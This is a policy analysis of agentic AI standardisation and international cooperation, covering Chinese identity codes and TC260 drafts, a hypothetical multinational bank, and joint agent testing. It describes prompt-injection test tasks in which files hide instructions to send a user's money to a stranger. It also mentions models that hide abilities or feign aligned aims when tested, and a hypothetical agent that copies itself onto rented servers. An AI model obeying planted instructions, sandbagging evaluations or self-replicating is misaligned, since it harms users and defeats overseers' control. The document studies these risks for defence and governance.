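The GB/Z 185 documents are currently guidance. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), a catalogue entry, dates the part on identity codes to 22 May. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that officials plan to make the codes mandatory once pilot users have tested them. Foreign companies might then need a Chinese code for every agent they operate in China. Under the Implementation Opinions, officials are also exploring a platform where people could look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates. If officials build the platform and make the codes mandatory, the platform could become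 a condition of entering the Chinese market.

On 29 July 2026, TC260 released draft requirements for safe interactions between agents and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) notes that the requirements are aimed at companies that provide agents or tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft recommends identity checks, access control, secure communications and safeguards for registration and tool use. The risks include "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent makes something up and another treats it as fact. The six agencies describe the same failure in their example of structural risk.

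China's draft is only a practice guide, but MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) links it to a recently approved project for a mandatory national standard. Companies therefore have good reason to treat the draft as a preview of that standard.

Chinese engineers differ on central registration. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) presents the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that Chang started in 2024. It uses W3C's decentralised identifiers, which let agents from different web domains prove who they are while users control their own identities. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom and other Chinese institutions, instead proposes gateways that register and authenticate agents on a network. American companies told Singapore's cyber agency in AmChamSG's *Feedback on CSA Securing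 Agentic AI Addendum* (2026) that ANP complements MCP and A2A.

Companies are also hedging between the two camps. Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation group that works on agent standards, according to Geopolitechs. SESEC reports that the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens belong to TC260's working group on AI security. These firms will want their products to work under more than one protocol, and may well build translators between the protocols. A translator adds a security risk because it needs credentials on both sides and could itself become a confused deputy.

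### One bank in four cities

Suppose the bank from the CSA example runs its three account-opening agents in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Shanghai.

The bank can design the most important protection once. The agent that reads strangers' papers has no access to existing clients' files, and an ordinary program confirms the registration number before another agent can open an account. Only the program's connection to the official company register changes from city to city. Each agent also has its own key, and a person approves the cases the bank's designers have marked as risky.

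| Part of the system | Built once | Changed locally |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Limits for each of the three agents | Connection to the national company register |
| Identity | Separate keys and an internal registry | Possibly an official identity code in Shanghai |
| Logs | Format, masking and protection against tampering | Storage location and who may read them |
| Tools and suppliers | Vetting procedure | Approved list, including the model |
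| Content | Checks for leaked client data | Extra filters in Shanghai for text that customers see |
| Tests | Attack scripts for permissions and keys | Documents in the local language, and all the results |

The bank's London, Frankfurt and Singapore offices could probably share a model, although each would need to follow its own supervisor's outsourcing rules. The Shanghai office would have a largely separate installation, with a Chinese model on the bank's own machines and logs that stay in China. The bank might also have to follow Chinese guidance for its sector, since the draft *Financial AI agent applications collaboration guide* covers how financial agents work together.

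The bank could simplify this by using one downloadable Chinese model in all four cities. It would have only one model to test and wouldn't depend on a foreign company's permission to keep using it. But the model's training might make it avoid politically sensitive subjects. Before opening a company's account, banks have to check whether the people behind the company hold political office or have links to corruption. If the model skipped news about a corrupt official, the London office could approve an account it should have investigated. A worldwide content filter could cause the same failure with any model.

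The offices will sometimes need to exchange information, for example when a client in Frankfurt also has an account in Shanghai. The Frankfurt agent could check whether the Shanghai office has verified the client and receive only "yes" or "no", which limits what a hijacked agent can extract. But under TC260's proposed data rule, even that answer might count as data derived from a protected record, so the bank's lawyers would have to approve the exchange before its engineers built it.

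### Whether a test result counts abroad

Mutual recognition means an authority accepts a test done elsewhere without asking the company to repeat it. None of the main frameworks for agents provides this across the bank's four cities. The joint guidance has no certificate to recognise. The Implementation Opinions promote mutual recognition of test results and certificates but don't mention foreign ones. Their aim is therefore probably to stop Chinese companies from paying for the same test twice.

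Some narrower arrangements exist. EU financial law lets supervisors in different member states recognise each other's "threat-led" penetration tests, in which hired attackers imitate real criminals against a bank's live systems. A test in Germany that included a bank's AI agents could therefore count in France, but the UK is no longer part of the arrangement. Germany and Singapore have recognised each other's security labels for some consumer smart devices since 2022. Agents would be harder to label, because a routine model update can change how they respond to the same attack.

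The bank can still reuse its evidence even if nobody has to accept it. In every city, it could run the same 200 attempts to open an account without a valid registration number, and give each supervisor the scripts and full results. Those would be more useful abroad than a single grade, since a supervisor in Singapore could rerun the attempts but would have no reason to accept the weights another country's tester had chosen for the grade.

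## What the differences mean for cooperation on frontier risks

Rival governments can set up a hotline without agreeing on what counts as an AI risk, but they need that agreement to compare incident reports or test results. They also have more to lose from sharing information than companies do. A government that explains how to hijack an agent may be showing a rival how to attack, while a bank gives away little by showing its test scripts to a foreign supervisor. China takes part in two of the four main channels for cooperation in 2026.

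| Channel | China's part | US part | Result on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | None | Member | A joint test in nine languages, and guidance for evaluators |
| Scientific exchange in Singapore | Researchers and companies, in a personal capacity | Researchers and companies, in a personal capacity | Research priorities and ten principles for managing agents |
| French-led risk analysis | None | None | General advice on autonomy, human approval and prompt injection |
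| US–China talks | Government | Government | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, with no published definition of an incident |

### A joint test in nine languages

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a December 2025 meeting in San Diego where members confirmed a new name and mandate. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

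Its largest project on agents is a joint test. Members published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on hacking.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tasks in the fraud and leaks part of the exercise. Some were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport, which a safe agent would refuse. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A few involved no attacker. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password, and it was supposed to leave that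 tweet out or ask the user. The tools only simulated their effects, so the agents never moved real money.

The testers used about 1,500 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The source datasets contain only 158 tasks in total, so most of the 1,500 are translations of one another. Translation also raised questions, such as whether to translate the names of an agent's tools.

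Agents did badly in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, with a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for the larger model and 35 per cent for the smaller one, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise based on conversations. But these figures overstate the danger, because a failure didn't always mean harm. In some tasks an agent failed if it refused to do the harmless part, and in others if it couldn't use its tools. The testers also deliberately used few safeguards, to expose the models' basic weaknesses.

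Two further models acted as judges, and people checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were more lenient. A country that relied on such judges could therefore report safer agents than one that used human reviewers, even if both tested the same agent.

The hacking tests had similar problems. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of exercises. In 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks, the agents had run into bugs in the test machines. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores.

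The members aimed to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary. They have since turned some of what they learned into guidance for outside evaluators, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that the members plan to work on agents next. At the same time, even friendly governments don't expect to tell each other everything. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but with "selective disclosure", which means holding back such things as cyber test data and methods for getting round safeguards.

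### What scientists agreed in Singapore

Staff from several of the network's institutes did work on a common text with Chinese laboratories, but as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, as well as people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. Two came from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The list of contributors includes no US officials and nobody from a national cyber agency.

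On loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Such a model might hide dangerous abilities or pretend to share its developers' aims. They also want ways to check the oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems. They describe AI that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing now and an early warning of something worse.

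A companion report covers agents that organisations already use. Two of its ten principles are least privilege and human oversight. Under the others, organisations should be able to trace each agent's identity, audit its actions, understand its behaviour and interrupt it. They should also test agents before deployment, check them while they run, protect them against attack and keep groups of agents stable. Most of these principles resemble advice in the six agencies' joint guidance and in TC260's guide. For each principle, the report compares rules in jurisdictions including the US, China, Singapore and the EU, and describes what companies do. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence varies a lot, and that multi-agent systems and their supply chains are still research problems.

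The contributors could agree on this partly because a research priority doesn't oblige a company to reveal a failed test or a government to report an incident. Sharing a list of unsolved problems still helps engineers in Shanghai and London read each other's published work more easily.

### What nineteen partner agencies signed

The French-led analysis is closer to the work of security agencies. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025) appeared in February for the AI summit in Paris, and 19 partner bodies signed the English version. The signatories include the British, German and Singaporean cyber agencies, India's computer emergency response team CERT-In, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, but no American or Chinese agency.

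The text is about AI systems in general and predates the official guidance on agents, but much of it applies to agents. ANSSI and its partners warn that hidden instructions can make a connected system leak data or run an attacker's commands, a more serious risk when the system controls industrial machinery. They advise organisations to set a system's autonomy according to the risk, the business need and how critical its actions are, with human validation where necessary. They also worry that after years of heavy use, people may no longer be able to take over when a system fails.

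Intelligence services can therefore sign a common account of AI risks with a fairly wide range of states, but the document describes types of attack only at a high level and contains no secrets. ANSSI and its partners also wanted cyber agencies and AI safety institutes to work out who is responsible for what and to share information on new threats. This would help coordination within each country before it helped international cooperation. In Britain, for example, the body that runs the joint tests is not the one that signed this analysis.

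### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The American and Chinese governments published different wordings of their September agreement. The White House's account of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, quoted alongside it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both governments expected the next exchange in or by November.

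Neither quoted passage defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Officials had also discussed early warnings and sharing information on AI risks, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two sides have something closer to a promise to open a channel than to a treaty.

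Trump and Xi put less in writing when they met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement in a television interview on 20 November. No written statement released after the talks mentioned it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

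These statements overlap less than they seem to. Bessent was talking about military decisions, whereas the Chinese phrase covers all AI and could apply to a chatbot. Neither makes clear whether a person must approve each strike or only the rules a weapon follows when choosing targets. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

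### A narrow common interest

Optimists about cooperation can point out that some AI failures would hurt both China and the United States. Suppose an agent copies itself onto rented servers in both countries with nobody directing it. Each government would want the other to shut down the copies on its territory. If both already use the phrase "loss of control", an official can raise the problem without accusing the other side of an attack.

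Casper and Mindermann argue more broadly that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of competing states and companies, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. For instance, a method for reliably stopping an agent doesn't make anyone's agent more capable of attacking a power station.

China's Framework 2.0 gives this view some support. Sheehan and Singer point out that it calls for countries to share information on AI threats as they emerge. Its concern about loss of control is more credible because the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, so officials had less reason to include that concern for show. But the domestic focus also limits the framework's diplomatic value, because it doesn't prepare for any particular agreement with other states.

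The September talks only partly fit the optimists' view. The United States and China agreed on a communication channel, but they don't seem to have done so out of a shared fear. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. A government can want advance warning of dangerous incidents without believing that AI might escape human control. Both governments probably want to avoid being caught by surprise, which is a more reliable basis for a hotline than a shared theory of AI would be.

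### Why intelligence services hold back

Sceptics' first objection is that the agencies that would have to share software flaws also have reasons to exploit them. The US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ protect their own countries' networks and break into other countries'. Both governments have formal procedures for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. In China, makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A centre under the Ministry of State Security runs CNNVD, the database used to count OpenClaw's vulnerabilities. Anyone who told Beijing about an unpublished flaw in a popular agent would have to assume that Chinese spies would learn of it, and Chinese officials would assume the same about Washington.

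Agents make it harder for governments to share information about security flaws. The maker can usually fix an ordinary flaw, and the information is then of little use to attackers. But if David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right that prompt injection may never have a proper fix, a new way of hiding instructions in the material an agent reads could stay useful to attackers for years. Details of how defenders detect a hijacked agent are just as sensitive, because an attacker could use them to avoid being caught.

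Official accusations from both sides help explain the distrust. In August 2025 all six agencies behind the joint guidance, with partners in other countries, accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of breaking into telecoms and other networks around the world. Two months later China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's national time. Neither accusation involved AI agents. The best-known accusation that did came from Anthropic, which said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Beijing routinely denies such charges. Anthropic knows what happened on its own systems, but outsiders have less evidence about who was behind the accounts.

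If the charge is right, an incident channel faces a particular problem. A state that uses AI agents for espionage has little reason to report what they do. If it lost track of one, it could claim that the agent belonged to a criminal or that the incident was an accident.

Some exchanges are still possible under this argument. Much of what defenders need is already public, including OWASP's lists of attacks and hundreds of OpenClaw flaws. Thai and Singaporean agencies have already drawn on Chinese advice about OpenClaw. China's CNCERT and teams from Japan and India also belong to APCERT, a group of Asia-Pacific computer emergency response teams that holds joint exercises. Those governments don't trust each other much either, but they can still tell each other which server is sending out malware, because the recipient can check this and block the server without knowing how the sender found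 it.

### One technology under two names

Sceptics also argue that common words can hide different aims, and the new American term for AI is an unusually clear example. On 29 September 2026, days after the summit, an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order didn't change the legal definition. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The State Council's text still uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

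Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, but under the American order the term also covers a hijacked office agent. A duty officer who knew only the researchers' meaning might think the channel was for catastrophes and not call about such an agent. Both sides could remove most of this confusion by agreeing on a list of ten example incidents, which would be easier to negotiate than a definition.

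The episode weakens the optimists' case more than it first appears to, though it doesn't support the sceptics much either. The two governments agreed on a channel while using different names for the technology, so they did not need a shared vocabulary to do so. The institutes' network has also continued since dropping "safety" from its name.

Differences in purpose matter more for cooperation than differences in terminology. Beijing's aims include keeping AI and political content under the Communist Party's control. On the American side, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. A Chinese proposal for joint rules on harmful content would probably fail because it would raise concerns about both political control and global governance. A proposal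 to exchange duty officers' phone numbers need not raise either concern.

### Which exchanges need common categories

| Exchange | What the two sides must settle first | Does it need a common risk framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Contacts, languages and a way to prove who is calling | No |
| Technical warning | A format for details such as server addresses | No |
| Incident reports | What counts as an incident and how serious it is | Yes |
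| Joint test | What counts as safe behaviour in each task | Yes, but only for the risks in the test |
| Unpublished vulnerabilities | Who may use the information, and for what | No, but it needs a great deal of trust |

In the case of the self-copying agent, an American official could call Chinese officials, identify the servers it was running on, explain that it wasn't an American operation, and ask for the servers to be shut down. The engineer disconnecting the servers would do the same work whether they classified the incident as "loss of control" or "system vulnerabilities."

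The harder problem is whether Beijing would believe the caller. A state could launch an attack and then claim that its agent had escaped. No framework prevents that lie, but the caller can make the claim more believable by supplying details that help stop the agent, since a real attacker would rarely want to give them. Someone also has to answer the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The September talks may help with this, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

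Regular incident reports are different because people add them up and compare them. If an invoice agent paid a supplier twice, that would count as a loss of control under some Chinese definitions but not under the EU's. China might therefore report thousands of cases and the EU only a few, even if their agents behaved identically. Chinese reports could also include agents that produced forbidden political content, which Western governments would refuse to treat as a safety failure.

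The two sides could avoid some of these problems by exchanging facts instead of categories. A short form might record what the agent did, whether anybody had told it to, whether people could stop it, and whether it had affected systems abroad. Each country could then classify the facts in its own way. They would still need to agree on when to fill in the form, perhaps whenever an agent acted against systems in another country without its owner's permission.

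Joint tests require closer agreement than a form does, but on fewer topics. Before scoring anything, the network's members had to decide whether an agent passes if it spots a hidden instruction and then refuses the whole task. They didn't have to agree on unemployment, political speech or human extinction. Fraud and leaked passwords would be good subjects for a test with China, since every government involved already regards them as harmful. A hacking test would be a poor choice because each side could learn from the results what the other's models can attack.

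The network has already translated its fraud and leakage tasks into Mandarin. A Chinese laboratory could run them on its own models and publish the scores and the agents' full records, and the network could do the same with its models. Neither side would have to give the other access to a model or reveal an unpublished attack. Both would need people to check a sample of the results, given how often the judge models got them wrong.
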